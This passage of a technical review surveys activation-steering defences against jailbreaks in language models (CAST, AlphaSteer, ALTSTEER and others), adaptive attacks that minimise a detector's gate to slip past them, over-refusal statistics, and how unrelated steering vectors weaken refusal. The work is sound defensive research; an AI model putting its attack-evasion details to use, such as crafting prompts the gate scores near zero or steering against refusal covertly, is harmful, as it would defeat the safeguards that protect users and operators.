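Both main studies tested Llama-3.1 8B, which allows a rough comparison. The model lost 8.9 points on MMLU at a clamp of 2.5 and 0.4 points after ROSI. But the two groups measured safety differently. O'Brien and colleagues counted refusals and found that the unsteered model refused only 59.8% of WildGuard's unsafe prompts. Abu Shairah and colleagues counted harmful replies and found an attack success rate of 1.6% on WildGuard's test set before any edit. Many of the replies that did not refuse were probably harmless. If so, much of the extra refusal from steering added little safety, despite the lost capability.

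Steering strength explains part of the difference in capability loss. With both refusal features clamped at 4, Phi-3 Mini lost only 3 points on MMLU and none on GSM8K, and most of the GCG suffixes stopped working. These losses are closer to ROSI's than to the large losses at the higher clamp values needed to resist PAIR.

The type of intervention probably matters as well. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, compared autoencoder features with ordinary steering vectors in Gemma-2 9B. The ordinary vector preserved more capability when adding refusal, but their comparisons for removing refusal show how easily such rankings change. Ablating features at one layer looked more efficient than steering with the ordinary vector at all layers, but the advantage reversed when they restricted the vector to that layer.

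The tests of over-refusal also differed in sensitivity. Alpaca contains everyday instructions unlike anything a model would normally refuse, so a model could become much more prone to refusing and still answer nearly all of them. WildGuard and XSTest include safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and Phi-3 Mini made its mistakes on those prompts. Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test ROSI on XSTest or on GSM8K, where Llama-3.1 8B's score collapsed as the clamp rose from 2.5 to 3.0.

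The jailbreak prompts used to test ROSI came from fixed collections, written without access to the edited models. The GCG suffixes in the Phi-3 Mini experiments had the same limitation, and mild steering defended well against them. ROSI's side effects may therefore have been small because no attack required a stronger edit.

Neither study included a model above 14 billion parameters with ordinary safety training, so the results may not hold for larger models. With the affine formula, Siu and colleagues made Llama-3.1 8B refuse 98% of harmless prompts, but the 70-billion-parameter version refused only 30%. Removing refusal worked about equally well in both: the 8B model gave unsafe replies to 84% of harmful requests and the 70B model to 78%.

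A decisive experiment would apply both interventions to the same models, at strengths that stop the same share of attacks. The attacks would include PAIR and a new GCG search against each edited model, and the harmless prompts would include XSTest. If ROSI could hold PAIR's success rate to 10% while losing at most a point on MMLU and GSM8K, the damage in Phi-3 Mini would seem to come from clamping autoencoder features. If ROSI caused similar losses at the strength needed to reach that rate, the damage would more likely come from pushing every prompt toward refusal.

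## Turning up refusal only on harmful requests: AlphaSteer and related defences

Steering a model toward refusal on every prompt makes it refuse more readily but does little to help it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Conditional steering varies the strength with the input, so that the model is steered strongly on harmful requests and almost not at all on ordinary ones. This can work much better than constant steering, but it needs a detector that recognises harmful requests, and the defence fails on requests the detector misclassifies.

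### Adding a detector to the push

Most of these methods can be written as

x′ = x + λ·g(x)·r

where r is the refusal vector, λ is the overall strength, and g(x) is a gate, a number computed from the activation itself. In constant steering, g(x) is 1 for every prompt. In conditional steering, it should be close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for harmless ones.

The invented threshold example shows how a gate can help. The model refuses above a threshold of 5, and adding 4 to every prompt made it refuse 97.7% of the disguised requests and 84.1% of the harmless ones. Now suppose that a detector, using information from other directions, flags 90% of the disguised requests and 1% of the harmless ones, and that the model adds 6 only to flagged prompts. It then refuses about 90% of the disguised requests and 1% of the harmless ones, which raises the d′ of its refusals from 1 to about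 3.6.

But the detector alone separates the two groups with a d′ of 3.6, so all of the improvement comes from the detector. Steering only makes the model refuse what the detector flags. If g(x) is 0 for a jailbreak, no value of λ will make the model refuse it.

### CAST and the maths problem

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST, which uses the simplest kind of gate. It compares the prompt's activation with a condition vector c, which represents a type of prompt, such as harmful requests. If the similarity passes a threshold θ, CAST adds the refusal vector, and otherwise it leaves the model alone:

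g(x) = 1 if sim(x, c) > θ, and 0 otherwise

To find the condition vector for harmful requests, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired them with everyday instructions from Alpaca. An automated search then picks the layer, the similarity threshold, and whether the condition is met above or below that threshold. Developers can also combine conditions, so that a model refuses prompts about hate speech or adult content, or refuses everything except legal questions.

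In one example, a small Qwen model was asked to name two countries that use the euro. It refused under constant steering and answered under CAST, although it wrongly listed the European Union as the first country.

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested CAST on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With CAST, all three scored 0% on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH. In Llama-3.1 8B, the similarity scores for most maths problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same effect on GSM8K, where accuracy with CAST fell from 74.6% to 0.4% in Llama-3.1 8B and from 82.9% to 1.1% in Qwen2.5 7B.

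CAST also missed some attacks. Sheng and colleagues tested AIM, a fixed role-play prompt that tells the model to disregard ethics. With or without CAST, Qwen2.5 7B refused 25% of the AIM prompts and Llama-3.1 8B refused 92%. The trigger apparently reacted to school mathematics but not to this well-known jailbreak. CAST worked well on other attacks, with Qwen refusing 96% to 100% of the prompts from GCG, PAIR and ReNeLLM, which hides requests inside tasks such as editing a table.

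The way developers set the threshold probably explains part of this. For its CAST baseline, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) chose the setting that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts. This does not prevent errors on kinds of prompts missing from the training set. Its version of CAST also checks only the prompt, so it would not catch a reply that turns harmful partway through.

A stricter trigger causes fewer false alarms, but it also leaves steering off more often. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports this for reducing toxicity rather than increasing refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, CAST preserved the model's capabilities but reduced toxicity only slightly, because the trigger rarely fired. Increasing the steering strength did not help.

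### How AlphaSteer constructs its push

Sheng and colleagues' own method, AlphaSteer, replaces the on-off trigger with a matrix Δ learned from examples:

x′ = x + λ·Δx

The matrix should make Δx zero for harmless activations, so that the model behaves as before, and equal to the refusal vector r for harmful ones.

The first condition uses a null space. Put the activations of many harmless prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix H. The null space of H is the set of directions at right angles to all of those columns. To find it, Sheng and colleagues calculate the eigenvectors of H·Hᵀ, which are directions ranked by how much the harmless activations vary along them (measured from zero). The eigenvalue gives that amount, and directions with an eigenvalue of zero belong to the null space. If Û is a matrix whose columns are those directions, then

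P = Û·Ûᵀ

is a projection. It keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and deletes the rest. Since P·H = 0, any matrix of the form Δ = M·P gives exactly zero on every harmless activation in the training set.

The second condition then decides M. If the columns of H_m are the activations of harmful prompts, and R contains one copy of r for each of them, M should minimise

‖M·P·H_m − R‖² + α‖M·P‖²

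This is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large entries, so a single formula gives the answer without gradual training. In one comparison, the calculation took 90 seconds and fine-tuning the same model to refuse took 20 minutes.

A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose that harmless activations are (4, 0) and (2, 0), harmful ones are (3, 2) and (1, 2), and the refusal vector is (1, 3). The harmless activations lie along the first axis, so the null space is the second axis. P turns (3, 2) into (0, 2). Without the penalty, the regression gives

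Δ = [0, 0.5; 0, 1.5]

with the rows separated by a semicolon. The last two prompts in the table were not in the training data.

| Prompt | Activation | Push Δx | Share of the refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Harmless | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Harmful | (3, 2) | (1, 3) | 1 |
| Harmful | (1, 2) | (1, 3) | 1 |
| Disguised harmful | (3, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.6) | 0.2 |
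| Unusual but harmless | (2, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 |

Every push points along (1, 3), and only its size changes. This is true of AlphaSteer in general. Because every column of R is the same vector r, the regression formula always produces a matrix of the form Δ = r·wᵀ, for some vector w. The steered activation is therefore

x′ = x + λ·(w·x)·r

and the gate is g(x) = w·x. AlphaSteer has no explicit trigger, but w is a linear detector that the regression has fitted to give 0 on harmless prompts and 1 on harmful ones. In the example, w is (0, 0.5). The disguised request gets only a fifth of the push because it looks nearly harmless, while the unusual harmless prompt gets half of it.

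In real models, the null-space guarantee is approximate. Each Llama-3.1 8B activation has 4,096 numbers, and about 14,000 harmless activations will normally vary at least slightly in every dimension, so an exact null space would contain nothing useful. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest 60% of eigenvalues as zero.

### AlphaSteer's results

Sheng and colleagues applied seven jailbreak methods to 100 harmful questions from AdvBench. They used GPT-4o to judge which jailbreak prompts the model rejected, and they report the share rejected as the defence success rate. They compared AlphaSteer with CAST, with constant addition of the same refusal vector, and with Surgical, which adds a refusal vector after removing the part linked to refusing harmless prompts. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5 7B.

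| | Jailbreaks rejected | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K score | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 20.6 | 97.2 | 96 | 67 |
| Constant addition | 100.0 | 71.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Surgical | 80.3 | 72.0 | 66 | 48 |
| CAST | 67.3 | 93.6 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaSteer | 97.3 | 95.6 | 95 | 65 |

AlphaSteer rejected nearly as many jailbreaks as constant addition and kept almost all of the model's usefulness. The maths scores come from 100 questions each, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the gap between 95 and 1 is too large for that. In the other two models, the average rejection rate across the seven attacks rose from about 49% to 93% (Llama-3.1 8B) and from about 25% to 98% (Gemma-2 9B). The share of safe XSTest prompts they answered fell by 1.2 and 2.8 points, respectively.

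These results are better than a constant push has given in any model tested so far. They also show that the harmful and harmless activations in this experiment were fairly easy to separate, because otherwise a linear detector would have failed. The training data did not include the seven attack methods, but 1,000 of its 2,000 harmful prompts came from a large collection of other jailbreaks.

Sheng and colleagues' additional tests show that AlphaSteer is fragile when it is trained on fewer harmless examples. With 3,000 examples instead of 14,000, Llama-3.1 8B's average score on the four usefulness tests fell from 67.3 to 52.9. With 1,000, it fell further, while the share of jailbreaks rejected rose to 99.7%. With fewer examples, more ordinary prompts have a component outside the region that the examples cover, so the method steers the model toward refusing them.

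Widening the null space has a similar effect. With 10% of the directions treated as null, AlphaSteer scored an average of 67.4 on usefulness and stopped 81.8% of attacks. At 90%, the figures were 63.4 and 97.9%, and at 99%, they were 42.1 and 98.8%. AlphaSteer therefore still trades usefulness for safety, although a wide range of settings around the chosen one gives good results on both.

Protection against some attacks also depends on the steering strength. FlipAttack disguises a request by reversing the order of its characters or words. Against one version, Llama-3.1 8B rejected none of the prompts at a strength of 0.4, 18% at 0.45 and 84% at 0.5, the value that Sheng and colleagues chose. A developer who picked a slightly lower strength would have had little protection against this attack, and would have found out only by testing it.

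Finally, part of the measured gain depends on the judge. When Llama Guard 3 replaced GPT-4o, the unsteered Llama model's rate of safe replies rose from 48% to 71%, mainly because the two judges disagreed about replies to Cipher, an attack that writes requests in a cipher. GPT-4o counted a reply as safe only if it clearly refused, while Llama Guard 3 also accepted confused replies that contained no harmful help. AlphaSteer still scored higher than the other methods, but the higher baseline left less room for improvement.

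### Varying the strength or the form of the reply

AdaSteer varies the steering strength continuously, based on the model's activations along two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, it reduced GSM8K accuracy only from 74.6% to 71.8% in Llama-3.1 8B, but from 82.9% to 7.4% in Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen's refusal of harmful requests in JailbreakBench also fell, from 95% to 71%. Kwon and colleagues have a competing method, and AdaSteer's developers might have found better settings.

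Activation capping keeps an activation's component along some direction v within a chosen range. With a lower limit τ, for example, the rule is

x′ = x + max(0, τ − v·x)·v

Activations below the limit move up to it and those above it do not change, so the limit serves as the detector. Capping can be selective only along a direction where ordinary conversations stay within the normal range and jailbreaks fall outside it. If v were the refusal direction, harmless prompts had a value of 1 along it, and the limit were 5, capping would push every harmless prompt up to 5.

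Kwon and colleagues' ALTSTEER changes what a refusal looks like. A short refusal gives the user nothing, so the method aims for a reply that declines, explains why, and offers a safe alternative. It adds two vectors, a refusal vector and an "alternative" vector. The alternative vector is the difference between activations for explained refusals and for bare ones, with any component along the refusal vector removed. Their strengths change as the model writes:

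refusal strength = a·(1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = b·(1 + √(i/T))

where i is the number of tokens written so far and T is the maximum length, 512. By token 128, the refusal push has fallen to half its starting value and the alternative push has risen to one and a half times its own.

ALTSTEER steers only if the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal vector, averaged over all layers, is positive. On maths problems and safe XSTest prompts, both models performed about as well with ALTSTEER as without steering.

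ALTSTEER raised the share of replies to harmful requests that offered an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6% in Llama-3.1 8B. But the share of alternatives containing information that would help with the harmful request also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Together, these changes raised the share of all harmful requests that led to such a leak from about 2% to 13%. ALTSTEER made little difference in Qwen2.5 7B, which already offered alternatives most of the time.

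ALTSTEER also did not make the models refuse more often. Llama's refusal rate on the four sets of harmful requests stayed the same or fell by about a point. This is partly because the gate opens when an activation already points toward refusal, so ALTSTEER tends to steer requests that the model would have refused anyway. A jailbreak that works by reducing the refusal component would probably keep the gate closed.

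### The trade-off inside the detector

Unlike most of these studies, Kwon and colleagues report how often their gate opened on harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows the effect of changing the gate's threshold in Qwen2.5 7B. The last column is calculated from the precision they report and the 39.4% share of harmful prompts in their test.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts steered | Harmless prompts steered |
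|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 96.7% | about 90% |
| 0 | 80.6% | about 0.6% |
| +0.1 | 59.3% | under 0.1% |

A threshold of 0 is clearly the best of the three, but it misses almost one harmful request in five. In Llama-3.1 8B, it misses 23.5% and falsely flags about 2.1% of harmless prompts. The harmful requests were plainly worded, so it could miss a larger share of jailbreaks.

If one request in a thousand were harmful, a 2% false alarm rate would mean that only about 3.5% of the requests Llama's gate steered were harmful, compared with 96% in the test. Many of the wrongly steered requests might still get a good answer, since moderate steering does not always cause a refusal.

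A better detector would improve both columns of the table. If models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, a detector based on the harmfulness representation might still trigger steering when a jailbreak has suppressed the refusal signal.

### Attacks the detector has not seen

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, tested AlphaSteer on Mistral-v2-7B while controlling which jailbreaks appeared in its training data. They measured attack success with StrongReject, which uses a small model to grade how harmful and precise each reply is. They report the average grade on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, so a score of 7 does not mean that 7% of the attacks succeeded.

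| Training attacks | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 |
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 |
| GCG and AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 |
| GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 |
| All six attack types | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 |

AutoDAN and GPTFuzz are automated methods that write long jailbreak prompts. The score for each attack dropped sharply once examples of that attack were added to the training data, but adding other attacks barely helped. Even the first version of AlphaSteer, trained on GCG alone, roughly halved the scores for the unseen attacks, so the detector did generalize to some extent. However, PAIR's score stayed above 35 until PAIR prompts were added.

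Sheng and colleagues reported much better results on unseen attacks, possibly because their training data included a wider mix of jailbreaks. The two groups also used different models and scores. Chen and colleagues had an interest in showing that AlphaSteer generalises poorly, because their own method was designed to fix that problem.

AlphaSteer also increased over-refusal. On harmless OR-Bench prompts that resemble harmful ones, it raised the refusal rate from 7.4% to 24.4% in Llama-3 8B, from 1.7% to 25.6% in Mistral-v2-7B and from 4.6% to 25.5% in Qwen2.5 7B. Always-on steering with ROSI did worse in all three models, with refusal rates of 31% to 36%.

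The defence proposed by Chen and colleagues does not need examples of jailbreaks. They train a small network f that gives higher values to the activations of refused requests than to other activations. The defence then moves each activation uphill in small steps:

x ← x + η·∇f(x)

The gradient ∇f(x) is the direction in which f rises fastest, and η is the step size. Training makes the gradient nearly zero around harmless activations and large around jailbroken ones. The gradient's length therefore controls how strongly an activation is steered, and its direction can vary from one prompt to another.

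To get jailbroken activations without jailbreaks, they start from harmful requests that the model refuses and search for directions that cause large, consistent changes in the model's later layers. Many of these directions turn refusals into harmful replies, even though the search does not target refusal. On average, 148 of 512 directions did so for a given prompt in Llama-3 8B, 185 in Qwen2.5 7B and 267 in Mistral-v2-7B. They then alternate between finding directions that the current network fails to correct and retraining the network on them.

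Between 29% and 52% of these directions were enough to disable refusal on a prompt, so there are many ways to break it. A defence has to handle all of them, and this one covers more by searching for its own weak points. It averaged 4.0 to 5.3 across six attack types in the three models, about the same as AlphaSteer trained on all six. Its over-refusal on OR-Bench, at 17% to 23%, was lower than AlphaSteer's in each model but still far above the undefended rates.

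### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive attack is designed to find weaknesses in a particular defence, while an attack designed without knowledge of the defence mainly tests whether the defence disrupts existing attacks. Chen and colleagues tested their defended Mistral-v2-7B with two adaptive attacks based on GCG, which needs access to the model's internal calculations.

| Attack on Mistral-v2-7B | StrongReject score |
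|---|---|
| GCG, no defence | 63.34 |
| GCG, not adapted to the defence | 7.10 |
| GCG, optimised through the steered model | 12.55 |
| GCG, also searching for a small steering push | 15.54 |

The first adaptive attack looked for a suffix that makes the steered model begin a harmful reply. The second also minimised the squared length of the gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖², to find prompts on which the gate is nearly closed. The score rose from 7.10 to 15.54, still about a quarter of the undefended model's. The defence withstood these attacks fairly well, but the result covers one model and one family of attacks, and a longer search or a different method might raise the score further.

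Sheng and colleagues ran a 200-step adaptive GCG attack against AlphaSteer in Llama-3.1 8B. The unsteered model rejected 57.5% of the resulting prompts, constant steering 79.5% and AlphaSteer 95.5%. Constant steering had rejected every GCG prompt in the main experiment, so the adaptive attack was clearly more effective against it. Sheng and colleagues attribute AlphaSteer's advantage to its push changing with the input, which makes the search harder. Gibberish suffixes may also produce a large value of w·x, and so a stronger push than the constant one, because they are unlike ordinary text.

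This was a weaker test than the second attack in the table. Sheng and colleagues describe a standard GCG search, which doesn't favour prompts that receive a small steering push. An attacker who knew w could also minimise (w·x)² to look for harmful prompts that the detector scores near zero. The search was not very effective even without steering, since the unsteered model still rejected more than half of the prompts.

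Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, provide a different kind of evidence that partially supports steering. They fine-tuned models so that a jailbreak version of a harmful request produces the same activations as the plain version at the last few tokens before the reply. For each layer, they then averaged the activation differences between the trained and original models into a single vector and added it to the original, undefended model.

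In Qwen3-8B, a strength of 1 had little effect. The undefended model refused more jailbreaks as the strength rose, and almost all of them at 10. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero up to a strength of 5 and reached about 21% at the highest strength. Subtracting the vector from the trained model had an opposite effect of roughly similar size, and at 10 that model complied with most jailbreaks.

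The vector had no gate, so a constant push can sometimes separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests reasonably well. This fits the threshold example, in which a moderate push helps if disguised requests lie closer to the threshold than harmless ones do. It also suggests that the choice of vector matters, because this one represents the difference between a disguised request and its plain version rather than between harmful and harmless requests. But the strength that stopped almost all jailbreaks also caused the false refusals. The paper's main adaptive attacks, in which another language model learned to write jailbreaks, targeted the fine-tuned models, so they don't show how well adding the vector would hold up against an attacker who adapts to it.

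### Who controls the intervention

A good detector helps considerably against users of a hosted model, who can only send prompts. They have to find a harmful request that the detector misses or that succeeds despite the steering toward refusal.

If the hosted model is open-weight, attackers can download the original, rebuild a similar defence from the published method and public data, and run GCG against their copy. The suffixes they find may not work on the host's version. A host can make this attack harder by keeping its training prompts and settings private, but the adaptive attacks above show that secrecy should not be the main protection.

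None of these defences stops someone who has the weights. CAST, AlphaSteer and ALTSTEER all work while the model runs, so that person can leave out the extra step. Writing AlphaSteer's push into the weights would not help, because that push, like ROSI's, lies entirely along the direction that ablation removes. Chen and colleagues' push can point in other directions, so erasing r alone would not necessarily remove it, but someone with the weights could delete the network f that their method uses.

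The same control also lets an operator make a model less safe. Sheng and colleagues warn that someone could fit AlphaSteer's matrix to −r instead of r, which would push harmful requests toward compliance and leave ordinary prompts almost unchanged. Users who tested such a model only on everyday questions would probably not notice.

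## Steering for harmless purposes that weakens refusal

Developers also steer models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as setting a tone or enforcing an output format. Steering vectors don't reliably produce the behaviour they target, and they can weaken refusal as a side effect. Refusal usually drops only slightly on plainly worded harmful requests, but it can drop a lot when the user adds a jailbreak. Researchers disagree about the cause.

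### Random directions and unrelated features

In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) steered models in 1,000 random directions, adding one at a time to a model's activations, and tested each direction on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Without steering, the models answered none of these requests. With it, Llama-3.1 8B gave harmful replies 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%, averaged over all directions and requests. Llama's rate ranged from 0.1% for sexual content to 13% for fraud.

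A language model judged the replies and counted incoherent ones as safe, so these figures should not include gibberish. People checked 100 replies that the judge had flagged as harmful and agreed with 94 of the verdicts. The pushes were comparable in length to the activations, yet Llama's MMLU score fell by less than 1%.

Because the models already refused every request, a disturbance could only raise the rate of harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows that refusal is easy to disturb, but not that random disturbances weaken it more often than they strengthen it.

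Korznikov and colleagues also tried 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1 8B. The average rate of harmful replies was again about 5%. Of the 1,000 features, 817 made the model answer at least one harmful request and 353 made it answer at least five, although a figure caption in the same paper gives 668 instead of 353. Among the random directions, 387 made it answer at least five. The most effective feature made the model answer 35 of the 100 requests. The features that worked best had labels that would not warn a developer, such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options".

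Testing a vector on a few harmful requests would not be enough to catch this problem, because a feature that weakened refusal for a request in one category of harm was barely more likely than average to do so for requests in another.

### Vectors for compliance and for JSON

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied a more realistic case, in which the developer controls the steering and the attacker can only send prompts. They built two vectors from harmless data and applied them to three chat models. The compliance vector was meant to make the models refuse fewer harmless requests, and the JSON vector was meant to make them reply in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. Both worked as intended. In Gemma 7B, for example, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from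 69% to 81%.

Both vectors also made the models less safe. On 400 plainly worded harmful requests from HarmBench, attack success rose from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3 8B with the compliance vector, and from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2 7B with the JSON vector. The table shows the results when attackers also used one of three automated jailbreak methods against Llama-2 7B. CoP combines persuasion techniques, and TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of rewriting at once.

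| Attack success on Llama-2 7B (%) | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoP (400 requests) | 77 | 95 | 88.75 |
| PAIR (50 requests) | 10 | 20 | 14 |
| TAP (50 requests) | 20 | 34 | 26 |

The increases under CoP are far larger than chance would produce. The other two attacks were tested on only 50 requests, and the JSON vector's increases there amount to two and three extra successes, which could be noise.

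The compliance vector's result is unsurprising because Xiong and colleagues made the vector by reversing the sign of a refusal vector, and subtracting a refusal vector had already disabled refusal in the 2024 experiments. The JSON vector is a better test of whether steering for an unrelated purpose weakens refusal, because an output format has no obvious connection to safety.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the damage happens in the first few words. A model writes each token on the basis of the ones before it, so

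P(reply) = P(opening) × P(rest of the reply, given the opening)

If safety training mainly teaches a model to open with a refusal, anything that changes the opening can change the whole reply. A JSON reply, for instance, starts with a bracket instead of an apology. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens. This fits their explanation but does not show that the changed opening causes the harmful replies.

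They also found that steering moved the activations of harmful prompts toward those of harmless ones. About 60% of the steered harmful prompts crossed a line separating the two groups. They drew that line on a two-dimensional t-SNE map, which distorts distances, so the percentage is only a rough indication.

### Fewer needless refusals, weaker resistance to jailbreaks

Over-refusal is one of the main reasons to steer a safety-trained model. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), Goyal and Daumé steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to answer more harmless requests that sound dangerous. They used five methods and gave each one examples or constraints meant to preserve refusal of harmful requests. The table shows the results for difference-in-means, in percentage points. Llama Guard 2 scored the safety of the replies.

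| Change after steering | Harmless but dangerous-sounding requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | +8 | −4 | −28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +10 | −2 | −16 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | +32 | −8 | −15 |
| Gemma-2 2B | +18 | +4 | −16 |

Steering had its intended effect, and the models mostly stayed safe on plainly harmful requests, with the clearest loss in the smallest Llama. All four models became less safe on jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé had chosen the steering strength by comparing how many dangerous-sounding and plainly harmful requests the model answered. A developer who tuned a vector the same way would have approved it without noticing that it made the model less safe on jailbreaks.

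The earlier threshold example, in which the model refuses above 5 and plainly harmful requests average 8, shows why a jailbreak would magnify the effect of a small push. Suppose a jailbreak lowers the average to 5, so that it succeeds half the time, and a steering vector then lowers the value for every prompt by 1. Refusal of the plain requests falls from 99.9% to 97.7%, while refusal of the jailbroken ones falls from 50% to 15.9%, because many more of the jailbroken requests were close to the threshold.

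### Vectors that raise or lower attack success

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found the same amplification with vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They tested six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on JailbreakBench. On plain harmful requests, the vectors usually changed attack success by less than 15 points. When the researchers wrapped the requests in one of two fixed jailbreak templates, some vectors changed it by more than 30 points. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50.

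Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally raised attack success, while steering toward coordination with other AI systems or toward opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it. Subtracting a vector had roughly the opposite effect to adding it. Steering can therefore strengthen refusal as well as weaken it, although an improvement can show up only where some attacks succeed before steering.

In the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, one of the safer vectors, sharply increased refusals of harmless requests, while the self-awareness vector, which raised attack success, reduced them. Both results would be expected if the vectors mainly changed the models' general readiness to refuse.

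Li and colleagues' averages only partly support their conclusion that larger models are more susceptible. Under one template, the average change in attack success was 1.4 points in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, 13.5 at 7 billion and 20.6 at 14 billion, but 12.7 at 32 billion. Their check on general capability is also weak, since Gemma 7B scored 22% on MMLU before steering, below the 25% expected from guessing.

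### Does the effect run through the refusal direction?

Li and colleagues trace the effect to overlap between a steering vector and the refusal direction. A vector that points partly against the refusal direction acts like a weak version of subtracting it, and one that points partly along it acts like a weak safety vector. To test this, they summarised each vector's effect as a slope:

slope = [attack success with the vector added − attack success with it subtracted] / 3

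The 3 is the difference between the two strengths, 1.5 and −1.5. Under one of the templates, the correlation between each vector's slope and its cosine similarity to the refusal direction was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five of the six models, so vectors closer to the refusal direction reliably lowered attack success. The smallest Qwen showed no clear relationship (0.15), although one appeared on plain requests and under the other template. Each correlation is based on only nine vectors, but a value of −0.93 would still be very unlikely by chance.

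Removing the overlap left at least three-quarters of the effect in place. Li and colleagues used directional ablation to delete the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction before adding the vector to the model. This reduced the average change in attack success by about 15% to 25% in the five larger models and by 11% in the smallest. They suggest that refusal depends on several directions, of which they removed only one, or that later layers rebuild the deleted part.

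A steering vector's component along one direction can correlate strongly with how much the vector weakens refusal, even if removing that component restores little of the lost refusal. Suppose that two directions, r and s, matter equally for refusal, and that every steering vector's component along s is four times its component along r. A vector with components of 0.1 along r and 0.4 along s has a total effect of 0.5, and one with 0.2 and 0.8 has a total effect of 1. The component along r predicts the total perfectly, but deleting it removes only a fifth of the effect.

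The slope also omits any effect that stays the same when the vector is subtracted instead of added. If a vector raises attack success by 10 points either way, its slope is zero. The correlation therefore would not show a general disturbance of the model.

Korznikov and colleagues found evidence of such a disturbance. They compared the 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction and found an average cosine similarity of 0.027. Among the seven most harmful, it ranged from −0.022 to 0.024. In Llama-3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the similarity between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of about 0.016 (1/√d). These features were therefore hardly closer to the refusal direction than random directions would be, and some pointed slightly toward refusal.

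They conclude that steering interferes with refusal in a more complex way. The poor transfer between requests supports this conclusion, because a vector that suppressed a general refusal signal should work on many requests. But they checked only one refusal direction in one model, so the features could still overlap with other directions that matter for refusal.

Goyal and Daumé's results also suggest that overlap with the single refusal direction doesn't fully explain the loss of safety. One of their five methods makes the over-refusal vector perpendicular to the refusal direction, then erases the resulting vector from the activations. Safety on jailbreaks still fell by 9 to 25 points across the four models. The losses were 3 to 6 points smaller than with difference-in-means, so removing the overlap may have helped a little, as it did for Li and colleagues.

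Overlap and general disturbance probably both contribute. The behaviour vectors changed attack success on plain requests by 1.5 to 4.2 points on average, which is close to the effect of random directions in the other study. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different strengths and judges. Overlap seems to matter more under jailbreaks, where it predicted which vectors would make the model safer or less safe.

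### Repairing a steering vector

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, looked for a better direction to remove. They followed the earlier repair but replaced the refusal direction with one found by numerical optimisation, separately for each steering vector. They aimed to make refusal words at least as likely on harmful requests as in the unsteered model, while keeping the steering vector's intended effect and not increasing refusals of harmless requests.

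They tested the result on three models, with vectors for three behaviours that respond well to steering. The table shows attack success averaged over the behaviours and seven types of prompt, including plain requests, templates and automated attacks.

| Average attack success (%) | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
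| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid less than half of the damage in each model. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and brought both Qwen models below their unsteered attack success rates. The optimisation used only plain requests and three templates, but removing the learned direction also worked against GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. Across all the strengths and attacks tested, the repaired vectors never raised average attack success by more than 5 points.

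The repaired vectors kept about 105% of their intended effect in Qwen2.5 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen2.5 14B. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered models. In Llama, however, the original vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) had cut these refusals by 5.6 points, and the repaired one cut them by only 1.8.

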